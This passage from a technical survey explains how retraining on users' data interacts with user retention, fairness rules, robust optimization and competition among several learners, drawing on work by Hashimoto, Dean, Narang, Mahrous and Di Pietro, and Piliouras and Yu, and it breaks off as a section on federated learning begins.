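With absolute loss instead of squared loss, no retention function makes the equal split stable. The best fit is then the median, which jumps to the larger group's preferred value as soon as that group has one more user than the other.

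### When a balanced population tips

To generalise the calculation, Hashimoto and colleagues follow the effects of one extra user. The extra user changes the groups' shares, the shares change the best-fitting model, the model changes each group's risk, and the risks change how many people stay. Multiplying these effects and adding the chance that the extra user stays gives the matrix

J = diag(ν) − diag(λν′) · G H⁻¹ Gᵀ · S

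Here ν′ is the slope of the retention function, and it is negative. Each row of G is the gradient of one group's risk with respect to the model's parameters, H is the curvature of the average risk, and S converts user numbers into shares. An equilibrium is unstable if J has an eigenvalue with magnitude greater than 1.

For K groups of equal size and equal risk R, the equilibrium is unstable if

largest eigenvalue of G H⁻¹ Gᵀ > K(1 − ν(R)) / (−ν′(R)).

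The left side measures how strongly the groups compete for the model, and is zero if the same parameters are best for all of them. The right side is the share of users who leave each round divided by how sharply retention responds to risk. In the speaking-speed example, the groups' slopes are −2 and 2, and the curvature is 2, so the left side is 4. The right side is 2(e − 1), about 3.4.

The analysis here assumes unlimited samples, and the smaller group still suffers because it has less weight in a model that both groups must share. In the earlier example of a dialect with too few speakers, the error rate was high because the learner had little data to learn from. Here, more data in the same proportions would not help, but a separate speed setting for each user would, because the groups would no longer compete.

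A model that serves both groups well may not last. In another example by Hashimoto and colleagues, a single straight line classifies two equally large groups well, but random fluctuations in accuracy are enough to start one group shrinking, and after 500 rounds it has almost vanished from the data.

Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stay or Stray*, derive a tipping point for recommender systems with a majority and a niche group. Each group's visiting rate rises after a good recommendation and falls after a bad one, so its visits increase as long as the recommender is right more than half the time. The recommender learns much faster than users change their habits. If the groups' average features, μ₁ and μ₂, have a positive inner product after an adjustment for the spread of the data, niche users start to drift away once the majority's share exceeds a threshold. When both groups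 visit at the same rate, the threshold is

p* = ‖μ₂‖² / (⟨μ₁, μ₂⟩ + ‖μ₂‖²).

If the inner product is half of ‖μ₂‖², for example, the threshold is two thirds. Greater overlap lowers the threshold because the recommender more easily mistakes niche users for majority users. If the inner product is negative, both groups stay. Shashidhar and colleagues also prove that the groups can't both leave, since the best fit would have to do worse than guessing for both.

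### Fairness rules and the reasons people leave

*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) examines how far such a drift goes. Its *monotonicity condition* holds if an increase in one group's share leads to a model that retains more of that group and less of the other. The paper considers a service that starts with almost no users, with the groups in the same proportions as among the newcomers. If the condition holds from each round to the next, the group with higher retention in the first round gains share in every later round, and the gap in retention keeps widening. If the groups start with equal retention, their shares stay constant.

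The condition is easy to meet. It holds if the learner minimises the average loss over everyone, people leave because of that same loss, and each group's loss under the best model changes whenever the groups' shares change. Suppose group A grows and the learner refits. The new model can't have a higher loss for A than the old one. If it did, its loss for B would have to be low enough to compensate, and the learner would already have chosen it before, when B counted for more.

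The group that the model serves worse does not necessarily disappear. When newcomers arrive at constant rates β_a and β_b and retention settles at π_a and π_b, the ratio of group sizes approaches (β_a/β_b) × (1 − π_b)/(1 − π_a). With equal arrivals and retention of 90% and 60%, the ratio is four to one. Small gains in retention have a large effect when retention is already high. Raising the first group's retention from 90% to 95% doubles the ratio to eight to one.

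Developers often try to treat groups fairly by equalising some statistic between them. Zhang and colleagues study three common rules for a model that makes yes-or-no decisions from a score:

- The same score threshold applies to both groups.
- Under *equal opportunity*, which they define here as equal false positive rates, people who should get a "no" are equally likely to get a "yes" in either group.
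- Under *statistical parity*, the same share of each group gets a "yes".

If people leave because of errors, all three rules can make representation worse. Under each rule, the learner can't raise one group's threshold without raising the other's, so it chooses a compromise that favours the larger group, as with the speaking speed.

A fairness rule can even create the problem. Suppose a medical screening tool can perfectly detect a condition that 70% of group A and 30% of group B have. Without a fairness rule, the tool makes no errors and nobody leaves. Statistical parity requires it to flag the same share of both groups. Total errors are lowest when that share matches the larger group's true rate, which is 70% if A is larger and 30% if B is larger. The larger group then has no errors, and the smaller one has a 40% error rate. If the share of each group that stays equals the tool's accuracy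 for that group, and each group gains 1,000 newcomers a round, the smaller group levels off at 2,500 users while the larger one grows by 1,000 every round.

Equalising the groups' losses would avoid this, because equal losses mean equal departure rates, and the groups' shares then approach the proportions in which newcomers arrive. But the right rule depends on why people leave. Loan applicants may leave because the lender rejects them, even if its prediction was correct. In that case statistical parity equalises departure rates, and equal loss may not. Departure rates can also be equal but high, so equalising them can preserve the groups' proportions even as many people leave.

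Zhang and colleagues propose using a model of how users leave to choose the decision rule. The learner calculates the equilibrium that each pair of thresholds leads to, then picks a pair that keeps each group's share of users close to its share of newcomers. This requires the retention function, which they acknowledge is often unknown. They also show that the drift can speed up if the decisions slowly change the mix of people who remain, for example by driving out the qualified and unqualified members of a group at different rates.

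### Training for the worst-served users

A learner may lack data on which groups its users belong to. Speech recognizers, for example, rarely record a speaker's dialect. Hashimoto and colleagues propose *distributionally robust optimization* (DRO), which needs only a guess at α_min, the smallest share of users a group might make up.

The learner considers every reweighting Q of the current data P that stays within a certain distance of P. For each candidate model, it finds the Q with the highest average loss, and it picks the model for which this worst-case loss is lowest. The distance is the *chi-squared divergence*, the average over P of (Q/P − 1)².

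Any group's distribution is a reweighting of the whole population. For a group that makes up 10% of users, each member gets ten times the normal weight and everyone else gets zero. Hashimoto and colleagues show that a radius of (1/α_min − 1)² covers every group at least as large as α_min, so the worst-case loss is at least as high as the risk of any such group. For a 10% group that radius is 81, although 1/α_min − 1, or 9, would be enough. A larger radius than necessary makes the learner guard against reweightings that don't correspond to any group of that size.

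In practice the learner doesn't have to search through reweightings. An equivalent form of the problem uses a cutoff η:

worst-case loss = the minimum over η of C · √(average of max(loss − η, 0)²) + η,

where C grows with the radius. Examples with a loss below η have no influence on the fit, and those above it count in proportion to their excess. With η = 1, an example with a loss of 3 pulls on the model ten times as hard as one with a loss of 1.2, other things being equal. The learner fits a model for a given cutoff and then searches for the best cutoff.

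The bound applies to a single round. To keep a group's share above α_min in the next round too, its retention must be at least

1 − (1 − ν_max) · b_k / (α_min · Σb),

where ν_max is an upper limit on any group's retention and Σb is the total number of newcomers. If α_min is 10%, the group supplies 20% of newcomers and ν_max is 90%, the group must keep at least 80% of its users. If DRO can push the worst-case loss low enough for that in every round, the group stays above 10% for good. Hashimoto and colleagues concede that this condition is hard to check. It may also be impossible to meet, as when two groups want incompatible things from one model.

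In the speaking-speed example, DRO sets θ to 0 whatever the groups' shares, as long as the radius is large enough to include an equal mix. Both groups return to 1,582 users. This is fair, but 63% of all users leave each round. Under ordinary retraining, by contrast, the number of users keeps growing and the average risk ends up near zero, so a company that judges success by its number of users would have no reason to choose DRO here. Hashimoto and colleagues justify DRO with John Rawls's principle that a fair arrangement maximises the welfare of the worst-off, and they mention the objection that this principle implies extreme risk aversion.

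The bound can be very loose. Suppose a classifier makes errors on 10% of users, spread evenly over all groups. With α_min at 10%, a permitted reweighting can put all the weight on the misclassified users, so the worst-case error rate is 100% even though each group's error rate is only 10%. The bound is tight when everyone in a group has the same loss, so that high-loss examples identify a group.

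DRO can also put extra weight on bad data. If 2% of a speech recognizer's recordings have the wrong transcripts, those recordings will have high losses under any good model, so DRO will emphasize them. Classical robust statistics would discard such outliers, but it might also discard a minority. Hashimoto and colleagues leave open whether any method can both protect unknown groups and resist bad data. They also advise against using their method for loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the people it protects may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination.

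### Stable models that leave one group behind

Convergence of retraining, covered in the previous section, doesn't prevent any of this. In *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, Jin, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove that a performatively stable model can leave only one group in the data. In their example, the groups are at 1 and 0 and start with 70% and 30% of the users. Each round, the share of the group with the lower loss grows by a tenth of the difference in losses. The larger group's share rises to 74%, 79%, 85%, 91%, nearly 100%, and then 100%. The model is then stable because it fits its remaining data perfectly.

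A stable model can also be unfair when nobody leaves. In a second example, members of both groups raise their scores to get past a threshold without becoming better qualified, and the majority has more means to do so. Retraining raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.625, where the model classifies everyone in the majority correctly but only about 88% of the minority.

Adding an ordinary fairness method to each round of retraining may prevent convergence. Penalising the variance of the groups' losses, for example, can destroy the convexity that convergence theorems rely on. Jin and colleagues also give an example in which repeated DRO alternates forever. The groups are at 1 and −1, and the first group's share is 0.5(1 + θ). When that share is 40%, the learner reweights the group to 60% and sets θ to 0.2. The share then rises to 60%, so the learner reweights the group to 40% and sets θ to −0.2,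 which returns the share to 40%.

But this learner uses the weights that were worst for its previous model. If it minimised the worst case over all permitted weights, as Hashimoto and colleagues prescribe, it would choose θ = 0 in the first round and stay there. The example shows the danger of updating the weights only once per round, but it is not a counterexample to exact DRO.

Their own remedy adds a penalty of ρ times the weighted average of the groups' squared losses. Squaring makes high losses count for more and keeps the problem convex. A version for learners without group labels squares each person's loss instead. Another version multiplies each group's weight by 1 + ρ times its loss in the previous round.

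Jin and colleagues prove that retraining with any of these converges if people respond weakly enough to the model, and that the response must be weaker when the penalty is stronger. For example, if the loss, its slopes and its curvature constants are all at most 1, and the strong convexity constant is exactly 1, the limit on the sensitivity ε falls from 1/2 without a penalty to 1/6 with the group penalty at ρ = 1.

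The following results for the group penalty in the speaking-speed example are again this reference's own calculations. The multiplier for a small imbalance becomes [1 + 2(1 + 2ρ)/(1 + 6ρ)]/e, which is below 1 for any ρ above about 0.045, so a very mild penalty stabilises the equal split. But with ρ = 0.05, there is an unstable equilibrium at which the smaller group has 39% of the users, and below roughly that share it still loses out. With ρ = 1, this tipping point drops to about 0.4%.

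A learner should therefore add the penalty early. Jin and colleagues' formula for small penalties also supports this, because the reduction in the loss gap is proportional to the product of the two groups' shares. All else equal, the reduction is about 25 times smaller when the groups are split 99 to 1 than when they are split equally.

### Planning over many rounds

DRO and fairness penalties choose the best model for the current round. Chen, Li and Zhang (2023), in *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models*, instead plan the whole sequence of models, aiming for the participating share of every group to approach 100%. This goal rules out cases where two groups participate equally only because both have shrunk to nothing.

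The method uses an approximate model of how participation responds to performance. In each round, a fraction of each group's non-users joins and a fraction of its users stays, and both fractions rise as the learner's model improves for that group. The learner starts with a trial sequence of models and simulates participation forward to the last round. It then works backwards to calculate how much one more participant from each group in each round would improve the final outcome. It adjusts every model in the sequence using these values as weights, then repeats the process. The method comes from control engineering, where it is called *Pontryagin's maximum principle*.

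Ordinary retraining weights a group by its current size, and DRO weights people by their current loss. This method weights a group by the future value of keeping it. It may accept more errors for the majority now to keep minority users who would otherwise leave within ten rounds. It can also accept fewer of these errors if more minority users are due to arrive. When Chen and colleagues added many minority users at round 50 of a simulation, the planned models favoured the minority less in the rounds before.

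In Chen and colleagues' synthetic test, 92% of the minority was participating at the end, compared with 32% under ordinary retraining and 28% under DRO, though the advantage was much smaller on real income data. The plan's quality depends on how accurately it predicts users' responses, and a real company would have to estimate those responses from people who may leave while it experiments. They also note that the method is computationally demanding for large models, and that a plan aimed at the final round can allow large disparities in earlier rounds.

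A company that plans ahead can have a selfish reason to be fair. *Virtual power plants* are businesses that pool the flexible electricity use of many households and call on those households when the grid needs them. *Fairness as an Investment* (2026) argues that spreading calls more fairly may keep more households in the scheme and so increase long-run profit. In a single period, fairness seems to lower profit because the operator passes over the most profitable households.

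### Do people respond to their group's average risk?

Most of these models make a group's departures depend on its average risk, but people respond to the errors they experience themselves. If errors fall on members of a group at random, this makes little difference, because any personal rule for leaving translates into a retention function for the group. The shape of that function can vary a lot with the rule. Suppose everyone makes 20 requests a round, with an error rate of 5% in one group and 15% in another. If people leave after a single error, 36% of the first group and 4% of the second stay. If they leave only after three errors, 92% and 40% stay. With the same gap in accuracy, the first group's retention rate is about nine times the second's under one rule and a little over twice the second's under the other.

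The assumption fails when errors fall repeatedly on the same people. If retention is exp(−risk), a group whose members all have a risk of 1 keeps 37% of them. If half have a risk of 0 and half a risk of 2, the average risk is the same, but 57% stay. Everyone who leaves comes from the badly served half, so the average risk of those who remain falls from 1 to 0.24 although the model hasn't changed. A developer who tracks the group's average would conclude that the service had improved.

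The rule for when users leave may matter for the choice of remedy. In the synthetic test by Chen and colleagues, people were likely to leave after one wrong prediction about them, and DRO kept fewer minority users than ordinary retraining. So did a method that was given everyone's group membership and minimised the loss of the worst-off group. Hashimoto and colleagues modelled departures using group averages and found that DRO prevented the minority's decline. The two tests also differ in their data and other settings, so they don't show that the departure rule explains the disagreement.

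Loss may also be the wrong measure of users' experience. Comments in Hashimoto and colleagues' autocomplete study suggest that users cared more about correct completions of slang than of common words, but the training loss did not distinguish between them. Shashidhar and colleagues offer some support for the idea that poor service drives people away. In logs from a commercial music service, they found a high correlation between users' departures and how well recommendations matched their preferences. But people with niche tastes might also leave because the catalogue lacks what they like, which better recommendations could not fix.

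The assumption of a constant stream of newcomers needs as much scrutiny as the retention function, because that stream keeps small groups from disappearing in these models. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), as in the platform simulation described earlier, the mix of newcomers depends on who already uses the platform, and a ten-percentage-point gap in the chance of getting a recommendation is enough to make a nearly equal population lopsided.

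Former users might also return, but they have no direct way of noticing that a model has improved. *Why Good Experience Can End Joint Activity* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people can go on underestimating an option if they learn about it only by choosing it. Whether people resume an activity then depends on information that reaches them after they have stopped. A company that fixes its speech recognizer for some dialect may therefore need to tell the speakers who gave up on it, and perhaps demonstrate the improvement to them.

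## Theory: users who choose among several models

So far, a badly served user could only stay or leave. Many users can also switch to a competitor, whose model may then improve from their data. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) works out what happens when several learners each retrain on the users who come to them.

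### Groups that move and learners that refit

Their model has several groups of users with fixed needs, and no more learners than groups. A group can be as broad as an age bracket or as narrow as one person. It can also be a kind of task, since people may use one chatbot for creative writing and another for homework questions.

In each round, every group first shifts some of its use towards the learners that serve it better. Each learner then refits its model to the users it now has, without knowing which groups they belong to. In the main example, a group multiplies the share of its use that goes to each learner by exp(−γ × risk), where γ measures how quickly users respond, and rescales the shares to add up to 1. If γ is 1, a group that divides its use equally between a learner with a risk of 1 and one with a risk of 2 would give the better one 73% in the next round.

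The *total risk* is the average loss over all users, counting each at the learner they actually use:

total risk = Σ β_i · α_ij · R_i(θ_j), summed over groups i and learners j,

where β_i is the size of group i, α_ij is the share of its use that goes to learner j, and R_i(θ_j) is its risk under that learner's model.

Total risk never rises from one round to the next. When the groups move, the models are fixed and each group moves only towards lower risk, so each group's contribution to the total falls or stays the same. When the learners refit, the users are fixed and no learner chooses a model that is worse for its current users, so no learner's contribution rises. Total risk is therefore a *potential function*, a quantity that the dynamics never increase, and the stable equilibria lie at its low points.

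The argument holds as long as no step raises the average loss of the learner or group taking it, given what everyone else is currently doing. Learners may refit completely or take small steps, and groups may respond at different speeds or take turns. Only the total risk is sure to fall, however. A group's risk can rise when other users join its learner and the model shifts to fit them, and a learner's risk can rise when users with different needs arrive.

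### Why divided groups drift apart

Suppose there are two equally large groups of users, one best served by a model at 0 and the other by a model at 1. The loss is squared distance, and both groups divide their use equally between learners A and B. Both learners then set their models to 0.5, and neither the learners nor the users have a reason to change. If A instead starts with 51% of the group at 0 and B with 51% of the group at 1, A refits to 0.49 and B to 0.51, so each learner becomes slightly better for the group it already had more of. With γ = 1, A has 89% of the group at 0 after ten rounds and 99% after thirteen. Total risk falls from 0.25 towards zero.

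Dean and colleagues prove that almost all stable equilibria are segmented, meaning that each group goes to exactly one learner. For any division of the groups among learners, let F be the total risk once every learner has found its best model. With the models fixed, total risk changes linearly as users move, and F is the minimum of many such linear functions. F is therefore concave, so its low points are at the extremes, where no group is divided.

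The exception is a group for which two learners' models are both already ideal. Such a group can stay divided between them, but an arbitrarily small change in the groups' needs is enough to upset the balance. Habit is a more practical exception. If a fifth of a group always uses the same learner regardless of quality, total risk still can't rise, but the group never moves completely, so the segmentation theorem doesn't apply.

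The process closely resembles *k-means clustering*, a standard method that sorts data points into k clusters by assigning each point to the nearest of k centres, moving each centre to the average of its points, and repeating. Here the groups are the points and the learners' models are the centres. Like k-means, the market can settle on a poor grouping. Finding the best one is NP-hard in general, even with two learners, if the models have many parameters. For a fixed number of learners m and parameters d, one method finds it in time that grows like the number of groups to the power m × d, or the 30th power for three learners with ten parameters each. Learners and users who each look only one step ahead can't be expected to solve this problem.

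The analogy also implies that if a group's risk depends only on how far a model is from the group's ideal, the groups served by two learners can't overlap in a stable equilibrium. When the ideals lie on a line, each learner therefore serves the groups in one unbroken stretch of it.

### The same users, two stable markets

Dean and colleagues show that a stable market can be much worse than the best one, using an example of the following form. Three groups make up 45%, 45% and 10% of users, and their ideal models are at 0, 1 and 5, respectively. The loss is again squared distance.

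| Market | Models | Risk of group at 0 | Risk of group at 1 | Risk of group at 5 | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One learner | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.0025 | 16.40 | 2.05 |
| Two learners, groups at 0 and 1 together | 0.5 and 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Two learners, groups at 1 and 5 together | 0 and 1.73 | 0 | 0.53 | 10.71 | 1.31 |
| Three learners | 0, 1 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both markets with two learners are stable. In the worse one, the group at 1 stays because it is 0.73 from its learner's model and 1 from the other. The group at 5 is served very badly, but the other model is even farther away. The remaining grouping, with 0 and 5 together, is unstable because their shared model would be at 0.91 and the group at 5 would prefer the other model, at 1.

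Which market develops depends on where the learners start. If users switch all at once, each group goes to the nearest model, so the midpoint between the two models determines how the groups split. Learners that start at 0 and 1 have a midpoint of 0.5, so the groups at 1 and 5 end up together. Learners that start at 0 and 3 have a midpoint of 1.5 and reach the better market. Two companies that both start by aiming at most users may therefore get stuck at nearly six times the total risk they could have had. Dean and colleagues suggest choosing the starting models with the groups in mind.

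The speed at which users switch can also affect the outcome. Suppose the single learner at 0.95 splits into two near-identical companies, each with half the users. If everyone switches at once, the groups at 1 and 5 both choose the slightly higher model, and total risk ends at 1.31. If users switch gradually, the group at 5 moves first because it has the most to gain. This raises the higher model so much that the group at 1 comes to prefer the lower one, and total risk ends at 0.225.

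The third group gets stuck because it is small. If it made up more than a seventh of the users, with the other two groups still equal, it would pull the shared model more than 1 away from the group at 1. That group would then switch to the learner at 0, leaving the group at 5 with a learner to itself. A smaller group pulls the model less, so it can be much further from the model without driving the group at 1 away. If a group of only 2% has its ideal at 26, total risk is about 12.0 in the worse market and 0.245 in the better one, and the ratio has no upper limit.

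Low total risk does not protect small groups either. Dean and colleagues note that even the best possible grouping can leave a small enough group with an arbitrarily high risk. They represent quitting as one more "learner" whose model never changes. Suppose using no service has a risk of 4 for everyone. In the worse market, the group at 5 then quits and the learner it shared refits to 1. Total risk falls from 1.31 to 0.4, even though a tenth of the users have left.

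More learners help on the whole. The lowest achievable total risk can't rise when a learner joins, since users could ignore the newcomer. Dean and colleagues also consider splitting one learner in a stable market into two identical copies, each with half its users. They prove that if the model was less than ideal for any of the learner's groups, the new equilibrium is unstable, and a small disturbance sends the market to a lower total risk. In the worse market above, splitting the learner at 1.73 eventually brings everyone's risk to zero, while splitting the learner at 0 doesn't reduce risk because its only group is already perfectly served.

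The gains aren't shared equally. The group at 1 does best under a single learner, whose compromise suits it, and does worse in either market with two. When Dean and colleagues simulated 50 groups and kept splitting randomly chosen learners until there were 50, total risk fell, but some groups' risks rose along the way. The theorem also describes a company splitting in two, which is not how most competitors enter a market. A real entrant may start with no users, and if its first model suits no group better than the existing ones do, it gets no data to improve with.

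This is more hopeful than the single-learner retention model, because the users one learner loses can provide the data that make another learner good. Dean and colleagues mention music streaming as a market segmented in this way, with Tencent leading in China and Anghami in the Middle East and North Africa. They don't claim that retraining is the main cause.

### Learners that fit only their own users

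Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) find in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* that learners in the same kind of market can converge to models that are arbitrarily poor for the population as a whole, even when a single model with low risk for everyone exists. They call this overspecialization. A learner fits its present users so closely that it serves everyone else badly, and because the others don't choose it, it never sees the data that would correct it.

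In this setting, each user has a favourite platform, from habit or brand loyalty, that stays the same regardless of how the models perform. With probability τ (the *preference parameter*), a user chooses the favourite, and otherwise the platform whose model has the lowest loss on that user. Users arrive one at a time, and the chosen platform adjusts its model slightly to reduce its loss on that user. The sum of the losses that the platforms observe is again a potential function, so the models converge to points where no small adjustment would lower this sum.

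The theorem applies when τ is at least ½. For any low risk level and any high one, there is a market in which one model would achieve the low risk over the whole population, but a learner converges to a model whose risk over that population is above the high level.

The proof uses a market with two learners and two groups of users. Each user has a number x, which has a mean of zero and a variance of 1 across users, and a learner predicts the user's outcome as a slope times x. For example, suppose the outcome is 9x for 1% of users and −x for the other 99%. The 1% favour a niche learner, which settles on a slope of 9, and the rest favour a mainstream learner, which settles on −1. Over the whole population, the niche model has a risk of 99, because its slope is off by 10 for 99% of users. A compromise slope of −0.9 would have a risk of 0.99. Making the niche smaller and its slope steeper can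 widen this gap without limit.

A τ above ½ guarantees this outcome because each learner's loyal users then outweigh the visitors who come for quality. Suppose the quality-seekers in each group all went to the other group's favourite. The loyal users would still pull each model closer to the slope that their own group needs, so the quality-seekers would go back. (At exactly ½ the two models would be identical, a tie that the published proof doesn't treat.) Below ½ that swapped arrangement can sustain itself, and where the market ends up depends on where it starts. At τ = 0.3, the example has two stable outcomes:

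| Outcome | Slopes (niche, mainstream) | Average loss users experience | Loss of the 1% group | Risk over everyone (niche, mainstream) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 9 and −1 | 0 | 0 | 99 and 1 |
| Swapped | −0.96 and −0.77 | 0.98 | 97 | 0.99 and 1.01 |

In the specialised outcome, every user gets a perfect prediction, so Dean and colleagues' total risk is zero. Narang and colleagues present the same outcome as a failure because one of the two models would be useless to most people. In the swapped outcome, both models are almost as good for the population as any single slope can be, but neither gives the 1% a decent prediction.

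The two papers, which share three authors, contradict each other much less than their conclusions suggest. Dean and colleagues measure the risk to users at the learners they have chosen. Narang and colleagues measure each model's risk as if everyone had to use it. The first measure is closer to what people experience when they can choose freely and their choice stays available. The second matters to a company that wants to win new customers, or to a public agency that will use one model for everybody. It also matters if a competitor fails. If the mainstream learner closed, its users would have a loss of 100 at the niche learner until that learner retrained.

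The example depends on users' loyalties matching their needs exactly. If people favoured platforms for reasons unrelated to what they needed from the model, each learner would get data from a mixture of both groups and have less opportunity to overspecialize. Narang and colleagues do little to test this in their experiments, since they assign favourites by clustering users with similar features or, for product reviews, by product category.

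### Querying rivals' models

Narang and colleagues propose that a learner query its competitors' models to learn about the users it doesn't see. Before training, it draws unlabelled descriptions of users or tasks from the whole population and labels each one with the median prediction of one or more rival models. During training, it alternates between data from its own users and these labelled examples, giving the examples weight p. Language-model developers already do something similar. For example, Stanford's Alpaca was trained on the outputs of an OpenAI model.

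The labels have to be good on average, and Narang and colleagues give four conditions under which they are:

- More than half of all learners are close to the best model for the whole population. The learner can then query everyone without knowing which rivals are good, since a median ignores a bad minority.
- One market leader has low risk over the whole population, and the learner knows which it is.
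- The learner knows a subset of rivals of which more than half are good.
- No rival needs to be good overall, but all have settled on models that suit their own loyal users, and the learner knows which platform each kind of user favours. It sends each query to that platform and so assembles general knowledge from specialists.

With enough queries, the learner's risk over the whole population is at most a constant times ((p + 1)/p)·ε + B, where ε is the risk of the best single model and B is the average squared error of the labels. Raising p shrinks the first term but not B, which comes from the rivals' mistakes. In tests on census data and film ratings, querying closed much of the gap between the learner and a model trained on everyone's data.

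The niche learner in the example could use the second condition, because the mainstream learner has a risk of only 1 over the whole population. With p = 1, and ignoring the small penalty on large parameters that the method also allows, the niche model's slope moves from 9 to −0.90. Its risk over everyone falls from 99 to 0.99, but its own users' loss rises from 0 to 98. A weight of 0.01 gives a slope of 4 and a loss of 25 for everybody, including its own users. The remedy makes the market worse by Dean and colleagues' measure, and it would make sense for the niche learner only if it expected to gain other customers.

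This conflict arises because a single slope can't fit both groups. A model that could distinguish the groups might learn to fit outsiders without becoming less accurate for its own users. Narang and colleagues say that a small p may be better for a learner whose main goal is to serve its existing users.

Querying requires a learner to know what non-users look like so that it can sample them. The guarantee covers only queries made once, to fixed versions of the rivals' models. Narang and colleagues leave open what happens if all the learners keep querying each other while they train, and warn of instabilities resembling model collapse, in which models degrade from training on generated data.

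### Learners that change one another's data

In the markets above, a learner that refits changes the loss of its own users but not that of its competitors' users. This is why a falling total loss can stabilize the whole market. In other settings, one learner's model changes the data that another receives. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, give the example of banks. If one bank raises its approval threshold, the applicants it rejects turn to the others, whose models now face a different population. Navigation apps also affect one another's data, because their routing advice changes the same traffic.

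The theory extends performative prediction to several learners by letting each learner's distribution map depend on everyone's models. An equilibrium is performatively stable if each learner's model is the best fit to the data that all the models together produce for that learner. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (2022) proved that learners who all retrain at once converge to a single such equilibrium if a certain constant is below 1. That constant adds up how strongly each learner's data respond to the whole set of models, so it doesn't show which learners affect which.

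Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, replaced the constant with a table of influences, the *reflexivity matrix* Γ, whose entries are Γ_ij = a_ij/μ_i. The number a_ij is an upper limit on how much a one-unit change in learner j's model can shift the slope of learner i's average loss, and μ_i is the curvature of that loss. As in the single-learner proof, the best fit moves by at most the shift in slope divided by the curvature. Given the distances between the starting models in two runs of the market, Γ therefore gives an upper limit on the distances after one round, and its powers give limits for later rounds. These powers shrink to zero when the *spectral radius* of Γ, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. Retraining then converges from any starting point to a single stable equilibrium.

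Suppose a one-unit change in a large bank's model moves a small bank's best fit by 0.9, a one-unit change in the small bank's model moves the large bank's by 0.4, and each bank moves its own next fit by 0.2. A change that passes from one bank to the other and back shrinks to 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 of its size, an average factor of 0.6 per step. Adding each bank's effect on itself gives a spectral radius of 0.8, so retraining converges. With quadratic losses and linear responses, the simplest case, the older constant is the square root of the sum of the squared influences. Here it is 1.02, which is too large for the older theorem to establish convergence. If the small bank's influence on the large bank doubles to 0.8, the spectral radius rises to about 1.05 and the new theorem no longer guarantees convergence either.

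The number of learners has a different effect here than in Dean and colleagues' markets. If a one-unit change in any learner's model shifts every learner's best fit, including its own, by 0.1, the spectral radius is 0.1 times the number of learners. Retraining then converges with nine learners, but with eleven, any error common to all of them grows by 10% each round if the responses are linear and all push in the same direction.

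Above the threshold, Mahrous and Di Pietro prove only that no general guarantee is possible. They construct markets with a spectral radius of 1 + δ in which the world is in one of two states, the two equilibria are far apart, and the observations are so noisy that the learners can't tell for a long time which state it is. Whatever method the learners use, and even if they pool their observations, their expected excess loss grows in proportion to time for up to about 1/(2δ) rounds, which is 50 rounds at a radius of 1.01. As Mahrous and Di Pietro note, this doesn't mean that every market above the threshold fails.

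Even below the threshold, errors can grow before they fade. Suppose there are two learners, and a change of 1 in either one's model moves its own next fit by 0.5. A change of 1 in the first learner's model also moves the second's next fit by 5. The spectral radius is 0.5, but an error of 1 in the first learner's model can become an error of 5 in the second's, stay at 5 for another round and then shrink.

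Nobody has shown that the spectral radius predicts instability in a real market. Each entry of the matrix describes how one learner's fit would respond if another had deployed a different model. Records of the two banks alone don't reveal this, since a recession would change both models at once. Reducing the radius is easier. Each learner can add a quadratic penalty for moving away from some fixed reference model, which increases its effective curvature and shrinks every influence on it. In the example with a radius of 1.05, a penalty that adds 10% to each bank's curvature brings the radius down to about 0.95. The penalty generally moves the equilibrium too, as Hardt's does for a single learner.

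### Cycles and chaos

Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, had already shown that such a system can behave very badly. Their motivating example is hedge funds that predict the same prices and move them by trading on the predictions. In their model, the outcome shifts against the learners' predictions in proportion to their combined influence L. Under mild conditions, there is always a unique stable equilibrium, which also minimises the learners' total loss, but the learners may not reach it.

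In the simulation, a model divides a weight of 1 between two signals, with p on the first and 1 − p on the second. The equilibrium is p = 0.7. With exact retraining, the next p would be 0.7 + L(0.7 − p), limited to the range from 0 to 1. This converges only if L is below 1. At L = 14, p starting at 0.2 moves to 1, then to 0, and keeps alternating between the two.

Piliouras and Yu study learners that move only part of the way, using a gradient method with a learning rate η. The update in the simulation is

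p(next) = p / (p + (1 − p)·exp(20η(1 + L)(p − 0.7))).

The slope of the update map at the equilibrium is 1 − 4.2η(1 + L). With η = 0.05, the equilibrium is stable as long as L is below about 8.5, so small updates remain stable under much more influence than exact retraining does. At L = 14 the slope is −2.15. Starting from 0.2, p goes to 0.998, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47 and 0.96, and never settles into a pattern. Reducing η to 0.01 makes the slope 0.37 and restores convergence.

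The disorder at L = 14 is Li–Yorke chaos, which means that there are cycles of every length and uncountably many starting points whose paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate. Piliouras and Yu prove that for any fixed learning rate, chaos sets in once the combined influence is large enough. If each new fund adds influence and none lowers its learning rate, a sufficiently crowded market becomes unpredictable, however low those rates are.

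The result does not require competition, since the theorem also applies to a single learner with enough influence. The proof uses learners that start with identical models and update in step, so they behave like one learner with influence L. The model also has a potential function, and the learners descend to its minimum if their steps are small enough but overshoot it if their steps are larger.

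Averaging over time can still provide some stability even then. Farina and Perdomo extend their result on mixtures to several learners, again without assuming anything about how the data respond. If every learner uses an algorithm with low regret, an equal mixture of all the past rounds is close to stable for each of them. To deploy this joint mixture, however, the learners would all have to draw their models from the same past round, which competing banks or hedge funds could do only by coordinating.

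## Economic models: contributing data and competing for users

In the models so far, users supply data as a by-product of using a service. Hospitals, banks and other organisations often choose whether to supply it, weighing the value of a better model against the cost of helping to build it. Economists model these choices and those of firms that invest or cut prices today to win users whose data will help the firms later.

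### Joining a shared model

In *federated learning*, many contributors, such as hospitals, train one model without pooling their data. In each round, a coordinator sends them the current model. Each contributor trains it on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model, which the coordinator combines into the next version.

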